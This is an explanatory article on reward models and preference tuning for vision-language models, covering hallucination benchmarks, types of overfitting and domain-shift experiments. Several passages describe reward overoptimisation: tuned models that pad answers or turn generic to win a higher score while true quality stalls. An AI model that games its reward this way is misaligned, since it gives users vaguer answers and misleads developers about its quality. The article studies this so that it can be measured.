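# Do reward models trained on similar data overfit, and do mitigation gains transfer to new domains?

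## Reward models, preference tuning and the meanings of overfitting

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score, meant to predict human preference. Developers mainly use these scores either to train a language model to write higher-scoring answers or to pick the highest-scoring of n answers the model has written (best-of-n selection). Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, go through the same kind of training, mostly to reduce hallucination. A hallucination here is a statement about an image that the image does not support, such as a mention of a bench when the photograph contains none.

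Reward models learn from records of which answers people preferred, and developers usually test them on records held out from the same data. A high score on this in-distribution test shows that the model can predict more labels of the kind it learned from. It doesn't show whether the model will rank answers sensibly when the photographs, the questions or the model writing the answers change, or whether a fall in hallucination on one benchmark will also occur elsewhere. Researchers tend to call such failures overfitting, a word that covers at least four different faults. Telling them apart requires knowing something about how the training works and how researchers measure hallucination.

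### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Raters find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two.

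To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it sets the probability that people prefer the chosen one at

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The loss for the pair is $-\ln P$, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs. Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the preference probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

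The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 by itself doesn't show whether an answer is good. The loss also keeps falling after the model has the order right, from 0.05 at a gap of 3 to less than 0.01 at a gap of 5, so training keeps widening the gap in pairs the model already ranks correctly. The usual test metric, pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. A few confident mistakes can raise the held-out loss while accuracy hardly moves (a gap of 3 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 3.05), which is a reason to look at both.

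For a vision-language model the formula is the same, except that $r$ also takes the image as input. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives this form. If the wording of the two answers is enough to tell which one the labeller chose, the network can reduce the loss just as far without using the image.

### Why a model tuned by DPO contains a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, tunes the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

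Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity in the starting model. The older objective is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For any reward $r$, the model that does this best is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

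It is the starting model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities from the two models:

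$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the score. If $\beta = 0.1$ and tuning has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 4, the implicit scores are 0.6 and −0.4, a gap of 1.0, and the preference probability is again 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Researchers can therefore test a DPO-tuned model as a reward model by computing these scores on new preference pairs and counting how often the chosen answer scores higher.

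In practice, though, the two kinds of reward model perform differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, built both kinds from each of six language models, using the same pairs and the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's particular words. The implicit models tended to rank held-out answers less accurately, and they did worse again when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. According to their analysis, raising the implicit reward of one answer may not raise the reward of another that means the same in different words, and may even lower it.

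Razin and colleagues use a proof and an experiment to argue against a rival explanation, that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. The model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs but could not produce a single correct route.

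### CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Mitigation studies use a few hallucination measures, which differ enough that a model can improve on one and show no change on another.

The oldest is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced for photographs from MSCOCO, or COCO, a large annotated image collection. A program picks out the words in a caption that refer to any of 80 object types, using a synonym list ("player" counts as a person), and checks them against the objects that COCO's labels and human-written captions record for the photograph. The result comes in two versions:

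$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

One captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. The bench is one of three objects in the caption, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ for the caption is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.

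CHAIR scores depend on how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of photograph. For LLaVA, an open vision-language model common in this literature, the second prompt made captions about 40% longer and raised the share containing a hallucinated object from 32.7% to 62.7%. It also reversed the order of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT, on $\text{CHAIR}_i$. Recent evaluations use even longer outputs. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, prompts for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). CHAIR figures from papers with different prompts or length limits are therefore not directly comparable.

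Li, Du and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are either sampled at random, taken from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or taken from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The common version has 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, or 3,000 questions per variant. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). Low F1 scores can be misleading because a model that always answers yes still gets 67%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. One early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered yes to 96% of the questions in the random variant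 and scored 68%.

Label errors distort the results of high-scoring models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-labelled all 500 photographs and found that the official answer was wrong for 9.3% of the "yes" questions and 1.7% of the "no" questions. Another 13.8% of the "yes" questions were ambiguous. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 of the 17 models they tested, but dropped to tenth after the labels were corrected. Many models already got more than 90% of both kinds of question right, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

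AMBER, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built on 1,004 newly annotated images, has a captioning part and a yes/no part. The yes/no part covers attributes and relations as well as the presence of objects. It computes precision and recall over the questions whose right answer is "no", so its F1 is not comparable with POPE's. The captioning part reports CHAIR per object, a figure called Hal (the share of answers with any hallucinated object), a figure called Cog (the share of mentioned objects that belong to a list of likely inventions for that image) and, most usefully, a coverage score:

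$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{annotated objects that the answer mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects in the image}}.$$

If an image has eight annotated objects, a caption that names five objects, four of them present, has a CHAIR of 20% and a coverage of 50%. Shortening the caption to two of the correct objects lowers CHAIR to zero, but it also lowers coverage to 25%. CHAIR alone would make the shorter caption look strictly better.

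*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) applied all three kinds of measure to LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after DPO on 8,386 preference pairs about hallucination. Its CHAIR figures come from Object HalBench, a captioning benchmark.

| Measure (%) | Better when | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, per caption | lower | 53.0 | 37.7 |
| CHAIR, per object | lower | 15.7 | 12.0 |
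| AMBER Hal | lower | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| AMBER Cover | higher | 51.7 | 49.9 |
| POPE F1, adversarial | higher | 84.2 | 83.9 |

Mitigation greatly reduced measured hallucination on captions but brought no gain on yes/no questions, where precision rose slightly, recall fell slightly, and accuracy differed by about four questions in 3,000. Coverage fell by nearly two points, so part of the gain on captions may come from describing less, although Alqahtani and colleagues caution that averages cannot settle this. They trained each variant once and report no error margins. Even so, a paper that reported only the first three rows would give a different impression of the mitigation than one that reported only the last row.

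### Four faults under one name

Researchers use the word "overfitting" loosely. For instance, *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model whose implicit rewards grow faster on easy preference pairs than on hard ones, a pattern that appeared on held-out pairs. Four other meanings matter more for transfer, and each needs its own test.

The textbook meaning of overfitting is memorisation. The network stores the labels of particular training pairs, so its loss on those pairs keeps falling while its loss on unseen pairs starts to rise. An ordinary held-out split reveals this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports the classic case in reward modelling, from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To save time, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields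 36 preference pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

The network overfit in a single pass, even though it trained on each pair only once. Each of the nine answers appeared in eight different pairs scattered through the training run, so the network could make eight separate updates on the same text. The team then put all the pairs from one prompt into a single update and averaged them, which stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy and loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that averaging also balances the prompts. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four.

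Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and held-out sets. Each answer appeared in several pairs, so if they had held out pairs at random, most of the held-out pairs would have consisted of answers already in the training set, and memorisation would have been mistaken for skill. They also found that validation loss was a misleading sign of overfitting in their supervised model, which was trained on example answers before any reward model was used. The loss was lowest after one pass through the data, but further passes improved the model's ratings from people.

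Shortcuts are harder to catch. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label within one dataset but is not what the label is meant to measure. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 70% of the pairs in one dataset and in 30% of the pairs in another. The rule "prefer the longer answer" scores 70% on any held-out split of the first dataset, because the held-out pairs contain the same regularity, but only 30% on the second dataset. An out-of-distribution test, on pairs from a source not used in training, reveals the shortcut. So does removing information that the task requires. If a reward model for image descriptions ranks answers almost as well without the image, its rankings depend little on the image. Li, Wen and colleagues found this in reward models that did well on held-out pairs and much worse on other datasets. Paraphrasing the answers, as Razin and colleagues did, exposes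 shortcuts in word choice.

Leakage concerns the benchmark rather than the training objective. In its simplest form, test items or near copies of them end up in the training data. Wang and colleagues chose fresh images for AMBER because so many vision-language models had trained on the popular annotated datasets, which inflates their scores on benchmarks made from the same material. A milder form comes from tuning to one benchmark, either by repeatedly choosing settings according to its score or by training on its question format. For example, *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) bases its main POPE experiment on a model fine-tuned on about 160,000 yes/no questions, which use COCO photographs, COCO's 80 object types and POPE's own wording. This is a fair test of skill at such questions but weak evidence that the model hallucinates less in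 general. A more informative comparison in the same paper trains the model only to locate described objects. In that setting, the proposed method still raised POPE accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it.

A search for duplicates exposes plain leakage. The milder form can be addressed with new test items, made the same way as the benchmark and used only once, after all choices are final. If the score drops on these items, the old score was inflated, whereas a drop on a different kind of item could just as well come from a change of domain. Faulty labels can also inflate scores, since a model can gain points by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein corrected such errors in POPE, including a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli.

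Overoptimisation begins after the reward model is trained, when developers use it to push a language model towards higher reward. The language model's answers change, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training pairs. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Zhao gives verbosity as an example: raters often prefer the more detailed answer, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the tuned model learns to pad its answers. Preference pairs collected beforehand cannot reveal this, because the new answers did not yet exist. Developers can test for it by increasing the optimisation in steps, with a larger n in best-of-n selection or more training, and having people, or a judge that had no part in the training, rate the new answers at each step. Overoptimisation is occurring when the reward keeps rising but the ratings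 do not. In Zhao's view, DPO has the same problem, because it only moves the imperfect proxy from a separate network into the loss.

These faults can make one another worse. Optimisation will find and exaggerate a shortcut that barely lowers accuracy on held-out pairs. Leakage can then hide the damage if the final benchmark shares the shortcut.

### What can shift

Domain shift is a change between training and use, and it can happen in at least five places.

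Even a modest change in the test images can increase hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the usual split of COCO with one in which the test images contain pairs of objects that never occur together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose for three of the four models, from 8.4% to 11.3% in one case. The fourth model improved, but it used an object detector trained on the test images.

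The task can change, as when a model tuned on descriptions has to answer yes/no questions; the flat POPE row in the table above is an example. The prompts can also change while the task stays the same, and a difference of a few words doubled LLaVA's CHAIR score. Finally, a different model can write the answers. This happens whenever a developer applies a reward model to a newer system. It also happens gradually during optimisation, so overoptimisation is a special case of domain shift.

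Finally, the labelling rules can change, which changes what counts as a correct prediction. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labellers and 72.4% on those in the training groups, a small loss given that the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Labels may differ far more between two datasets with different instructions. Li, Wen and colleagues explicitly make the necessary assumption that their datasets are all meant to reward faithful and helpful answers, although they differ in annotation method and in the model that wrote the answers. Where that assumption fails, a reward model can lose accuracy on a second dataset even if it learned nothing false from the first.

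The ranking of reward models can depend on which of these changes a test includes. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but matched or beat them when the subject moved from general chat to mathematics and code.

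## A hallucination reward model trained and tested on COCO photographs

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023), from the data-labelling company Scale AI, reports an early test of whether a hallucination reward model works on answers from models it wasn't trained on. The team built a dataset called M-HalDetect from one vision-language model's descriptions of COCO photographs and trained a reward model on it. They then used the reward model to choose among descriptions by two other models, also of COCO photographs. Both models improved, but by very different amounts.

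### The labels and the reward model

The team took 4,000 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set. They avoided the training set because vision-language models trained on it might repeat memorised text. They then sampled four detailed descriptions of each photograph from InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, for a total of 16,000.

Ten annotators who had passed a training course labelled segments of the descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure, often giving different labels to parts of the same sentence. "Analysis" meant interpretation, such as a remark that a picture captures the bustle of city life. "Inaccurate" included wrong attributes and relationships as well as absent objects, so the labels cover errors that CHAIR cannot detect. Unmarked words counted as accurate, so an overlooked error made a description look more truthful than it was.

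The training set had 3,200 photographs and the development set had 800. All four descriptions of a photograph went into the same set, so a reward model couldn't do well on the development set by memorising images or answers. The test was still in-distribution, because both sets used the same image collection, description writer, prompts and labelling rules.

Gunjal and colleagues built the reward model from InstructBLIP itself, replacing its output layer with a classifier trained to predict a label at the end of each sentence. They did not use the Bradley-Terry formula because M-HalDetect has no preference pairs. A sentence with any inaccurate or unsure part counted as inaccurate. A binary version, which merged analysis with accurate text, labelled 79.2% of development sentences correctly. A ternary version, which had the harder task of keeping analysis as a third class, labelled 71.4% correctly.

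Accuracy was higher, at 83.9% and 77.2%, when the model judged the annotators' original segments. This required someone to have already marked where each segment began and ended, so Gunjal and colleagues scored new descriptions sentence by sentence. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx, 2024) later tested detectors without that requirement. The detectors reached an F1 of about 82% when the segments were already marked, but at most about 33% when they also had to find the segments.

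One version of the reward model had an F1 score of 71.4% when trained on a quarter of the training set, 73.9% on half and 74.1% on all of it. More InstructBLIP descriptions of COCO photographs would probably have added little, but the experiment can't show how much descriptions from other sources, or of other kinds of image, would have added.

### Selecting descriptions and tuning the model

To score a description of $m$ sentences, the team averaged the reward model's verdicts. If $p_i$ is the probability it gives to sentence $i$ being free of hallucination, the score is

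$$S = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i .$$

Lower scores are better, so best-of-n selection keeps the description with the lowest score. A description whose sentences all have $p_i = 0.9$ scores 0.11, and one whose sentences all have $p_i = 0.5$ scores 0.69.

The binary reward model took a shortcut by giving very good scores to analysis, perhaps because a subjective remark is easier to recognise as harmless than a factual claim is to verify. Selecting descriptions with it would have favoured those full of opinion. Its accuracy on the development set did not reveal this problem. The team noticed it only when they began ranking whole descriptions, and they switched to the ternary version.

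They also tuned InstructBLIP directly, with a variant of DPO that they call fine-grained DPO. Instead of comparing two whole answers, the variant takes one labelled segment $y$ at a time, with $x$ standing for the image, the prompt and all the text before the segment, and computes

$$r = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if the segment is accurate,} \\ -\ln \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if it is inaccurate.} \end{cases}$$

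At the start of training, $r = 0$ and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, the team's setting, making an inaccurate segment about seven times less likely gives $r = -2$ and lowers its loss to 0.31. The method gets more signal from each description than a single label for the whole description would provide. But without a second answer the $Z(x)$ term no longer cancels, so the derivation of DPO doesn't apply and the method has to be justified by its results.

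Gunjal and colleagues tried ignoring analysis and also tried training against it as if it were inaccurate. Training against it brought no clear benefit and may have increased hallucination when they sampled at higher temperatures (with more randomness). They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends on a sentence of analysis. A model trained to avoid such sentences tends to keep writing and may run out of accurate things to describe. They also tried tuning InstructBLIP's whole language model, but stopped after early runs overfitted and became unstable.

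### The human evaluation

For the final test, people labelled descriptions of 50 other COCO photographs under the same rules. The hallucination rate was the number of inaccurate words divided by the total number of words, excluding analysis. The table gives the truthful share, which is one minus this rate. The last two columns compare the reduction in hallucination calculated from these shares with the reduction reported in the paper's abstract.

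| Model and method | Truthful before (%) | Truthful after (%) | Implied reduction (%) | Reduction in abstract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, best-of-64 | 71 | 87 | 55 | 55 |
| InstructBLIP, fine-grained DPO | 71 | 83 | 41 | 41 |
| LLaVA, best-of-16 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 15 | 15 |
| mPLUG-Owl, best-of-16 | 47.6 | 70.7 | 44 | 57 |

The 57% reduction reported for mPLUG-Owl is inconsistent with its hallucinated share, which fell from 52.4% to 29.3%, a reduction of 44%. A 57% reduction would have required a truthful share of about 77.5%. Gunjal and colleagues kept the 57% figure in the abstract of the version published in the 2024 AAAI proceedings. The 44% figure is safer to cite because the reductions in the other three rows match the same calculation from the reported shares.

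Fifty photographs is a small sample, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the descriptions are of similar length, each supplies about 2% of the words, so LLaVA's rise of 2.9 points equals the words in about one and a half descriptions. That rise could easily come from the choice of photographs, as could the four-point difference between best-of-64 and fine-grained DPO. Chance is much less likely to explain the gains of 16 points for InstructBLIP and 23 points for mPLUG-Owl.

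The team found diminishing returns in the reward score as n grew, but they could not afford human ratings across the same range. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether truthfulness kept improving along with the score as optimization against the reward model increased.

### More generic descriptions

In their conclusion, Gunjal and colleagues mention "hints of overfitting to our training objective", with some descriptions becoming slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. They did not measure this or say whether they noticed it after selection, tuning or both. In the previous section's terms, the problem is closer to overoptimisation than to memorisation. The training objective penalised errors and gave no credit for detail, so the descriptions may have lost detail.

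A hallucination rate doesn't measure this. If a description has 40 words of factual content, ten of which wrongly describe a second skateboarder, its hallucination rate is 25%. Replacing those ten words with a vague but true remark that several other things are visible lowers the rate to zero, although the reader learns nothing new about the photograph. The rate also doesn't measure the loss of correct details. For a photograph of a brown terrier chasing a frisbee in a park, "a brown terrier chasing a frisbee" and "an animal in a park" both have a rate of zero.

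The team anticipated part of the problem. They point out that a model that writes nothing never hallucinates, and they left analysis out of the hallucination rate so that a model couldn't lower it by padding its answers with opinion, though it could still pad them with bland factual statements.

The reward score has the same weakness because it is an average over sentences. A description of two sentences with $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.5$ scores 0.40. Adding two safe, empty sentences with $p = 0.98$ each improves the score to 0.21, even though the doubtful sentence is still there. A bias in the detector could make this worse. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) asked a range of vision-language models to judge sentences from image descriptions. They broke down the scores by position for two of these detectors, GPT-4o and Llama-4, and both gave higher scores to sentences near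 the beginning, whether or not they were correct. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences tend to be generic overviews and that the models prefer such text.

Later studies measured the loss of detail that Gunjal and colleagues saw only hints of. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) reports that existing mitigation methods mostly made captions more precise while lowering recall, the share of the image's contents that a caption mentions. Word count is not a reliable way to detect this loss, because the preference-tuned models in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) named fewer kinds of object while their captions stayed long. A coverage score such as AMBER's would detect it.

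### New writers, but the same photographs

The LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl results test one kind of domain shift, a change in the model that writes the answers. The reward model was trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions, yet the answers it picked from mPLUG-Owl were far more truthful than that model's usual output. This is good evidence that the reward model learned something more general than InstructBLIP's particular mistakes.

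It is harder to tell how much accuracy the reward model lost when it ranked other models' descriptions. The main InstructBLIP result used 64 candidates and the other two used 16, so the gains are not directly comparable. The gain from best-of-n selection depends on how much the candidates differ as well as how well the reward model ranks them. If all 16 LLaVA descriptions of a photograph are about 80% truthful, even a perfect ranking gains very little. LLaVA's small improvement is therefore compatible with good ranking, poor ranking or an unlucky sample. LLaVA was also not a fully independent test, because InstructBLIP had learned to write detailed descriptions partly from LLaVA's instruction data.

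The reward scores themselves did not transfer. LLaVA's selected descriptions scored 0.159, much better than the 0.26 of InstructBLIP's best-of-64 descriptions (lower is better), but people found them less truthful, at 83.4% against 87%. This is more surprising than it would be with a Bradley-Terry model, because the M-HalDetect reward model outputs probabilities, which should mean the same thing whoever wrote the text. The scores correspond to a typical probability per sentence of 85% for LLaVA and 77% for InstructBLIP, so the reward model gave higher probabilities to the descriptions with more errors.

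One explanation is that LLaVA makes mistakes that InstructBLIP rarely makes, so the reward model never learned to recognise them. Another is that the reward score averages over sentences while the human measure counts words, so a model whose errors fill a few long sentences would look better on the reward score. Chance may also have contributed, since the gap is 3.6 points on 50 photographs. Whatever the cause, Gunjal and colleagues' claim that their reward scores correlate strongly with human judgements doesn't justify using the scores to rank different models. Choosing among one model's answers to one prompt is less demanding, because an error that shifts all of that model's scores equally doesn't change the choice.

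The tests didn't cover other kinds of shift. All the photographs came from COCO, so the results don't show how the reward model would do on charts, medical scans or even photographs from another collection. All the prompts were requests for a description, so the results also don't cover short factual questions or multi-step reasoning about an image. The labelling rules stayed the same too.

Saito and colleagues give some idea of how much changing only the model that writes the descriptions can affect hallucination detection. They collected human labels on about 104,000 sentences, most of them from ten vision-language models describing images from COCO and from CC12M, a more varied web collection. They compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The table compares four detectors'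 results on M-HalDetect with their results on sentences from two of the newer models, ShareGPT (a captioning model from 2023) and GPT-4o.

| Detector (AUROC, %) | M-HalDetect | ShareGPT's descriptions | GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.7 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 83.0 | 73.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-4 109B | 82.8 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.4 | 81.5 | 69.7 |

All four detectors did worst on GPT-4o's descriptions. ShareGPT and GPT-4o described images from the same two collections, so the difference between the last two columns comes mainly from the descriptions, not the images. GPT-4o made errors in about 8% of its sentences and ShareGPT in about 27%, and stronger models tend to make subtler errors. Detectors also did poorly on their own output. Llama-4 109B reached only 59.9% on its own descriptions, so a reward model may also do poorly if it is built, as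 Gunjal and colleagues' was, from the model whose answers it will judge.

These detectors were prompted and had no training on M-HalDetect, so overfitting to that dataset can't explain their lower scores elsewhere. The newer descriptions are harder to check. A reward model trained on InstructBLIP's descriptions would probably lose accuracy on GPT-4o's even if it had learned no shortcuts. To attribute that loss to overfitting, researchers would have to show that it is larger than the loss of a comparable detector that never trained on InstructBLIP's descriptions.

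## Image-and-text reward models trained on one preference dataset and tested on others

Gunjal and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the descriptions, but Li, Wen and colleagues (ICML 2025) changed the whole dataset. They trained a reward model on each of three public collections of preference pairs and tested every model on all three. Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the training and test pairs came from the same collection and 68.1% when they came from different ones. They spend most of the paper arguing that the models had learned to recognise the chosen answer by its wording and made little use of the image.

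### Three ways to make a preference pair

VLFeedback (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the three datasets, contains about 82,400 instructions on 67,000 images, from ordinary photographs to medical scans and documents. At least four models from a pool of 12 answered each instruction. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, rated each answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (agreement with the image) and ethics. The ratings produce about 399,000 preference pairs without human labelling.

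POVID's chosen answers all come from LLaVA's instruction data. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, took 17,000 examples from that data and treated the existing answers as correct. To create the rejected answers, they had GPT-4V rewrite each one to include plausible errors. In one example, the original answer describes two men in a small boat with a television on board, and GPT-4V's version says the men have fishing poles.

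RLHF-V works in the opposite direction, from a flawed answer to a better one. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the hallucinated segments in answers by Muffin, a vision-language model, and used the corrected answer as the chosen one. Answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, and positions and numbers were the next most common. Yu and colleagues describe 1,400 prompts, while the version Li, Wen and colleagues used has 5,665.

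### The three-by-three matrix

Li, Wen and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single score. They trained each model for one pass through the training data with the Bradley-Terry loss and froze the vision encoder, which processes the image. The test sets contained 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 each from POVID and RLHF-V, and the training and test splits shared no images. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

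| Training set | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The POVID-trained model correctly ranked every pair in its own test set but only 191 of the 400 RLHF-V pairs (48%). The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the RLHF-V result is indistinguishable from guessing. A developer who had seen only the in-distribution scores would have picked this model as the best of the three.

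Accuracy didn't always fall on a new dataset. The model trained on VLFeedback did slightly better on POVID than on its own test set. POVID's planted errors may be easy to spot, and the two datasets differ less than they appear to because VLFeedback, like POVID, takes some of its instructions from LLaVA's data. The RLHF-V test set was the hardest for models trained on other datasets.

The pattern has recurred with MM-RLHF, a newer preference dataset. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on 50,000 MM-RLHF examples scored 94.7% on the dataset's own benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Training on VLFeedback instead gave 81.8% and 63.4% on the same two benchmarks. Adding a large amount of uncurated data to the paper's own training mix raised accuracy on the MM-RLHF benchmark from 84.7% to 92.9% but lowered accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 79.3% to 74.2%.

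VLFeedback's size does not seem to explain why it was the best training set. It had 79,258 training instructions, against 16,336 for POVID and 5,265 for RLHF-V, but Li, Wen and colleagues also trained models on random samples of it. With only 3,000 instructions, the model still scored 90.3% on POVID and 67.3% on RLHF-V, almost the same as with the full set. Its POVID score was 15 points higher than that of the model trained on all of RLHF-V.

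However, the comparison equalises the number of instructions, not the number of pairs. VLFeedback has four answers per instruction, which yield nearly five usable pairs on average, so 3,000 instructions could supply over 14,000 pairs, though this is still fewer than POVID has. The experiment also doesn't show which property of VLFeedback helped, because its 12 answer-writing models, mixture of tasks and labelling method all differ from those of the other two collections.

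### Removing the images

Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images from training, testing or both to find out how much the models depended on the text. Each model in the table was tested on held-out pairs from its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
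| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model that never saw an image could choose between two descriptions of it almost as accurately as a model that did. The last row is better evidence about ordinary training, because those models had the images throughout training and could have learned to compare each answer with its image, yet they lost only 2.8 points when the images were removed. Models tuned by DPO can also underuse the image.

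Some of this accuracy is legitimate. VLFeedback rewards helpfulness, and a reader can often recognise an irrelevant or rambling answer without the image. That explanation applies less to POVID and RLHF-V, because their labels are meant to depend on whether a statement matches the image. General knowledge helps a little, since a strange claim is more likely to be false, but it can hardly account for 99.5% accuracy.

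A text-only model ranked 85.5% of the RLHF-V pairs correctly, which also undermines an argument for correcting answers by hand. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into the preferred behaviour, a shallow bias in the data (such as more frequent use of certain words) and random variation in phrasing. They argue that corrections isolate the preferred behaviour because annotators change only the faulty segments. If corrections left no other trace in the wording, a text-only model would have had little basis for ranking the pairs.

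Models that never trained on the dataset can also score almost as well without images. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, prompted six vision-language models to choose between pairs of answers. Removing the image lowered scores by less than three points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where GPT-4o fell from 66.5% to 65.5%, and by less than five on VL-RewardBench. The models tended to favour the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail.

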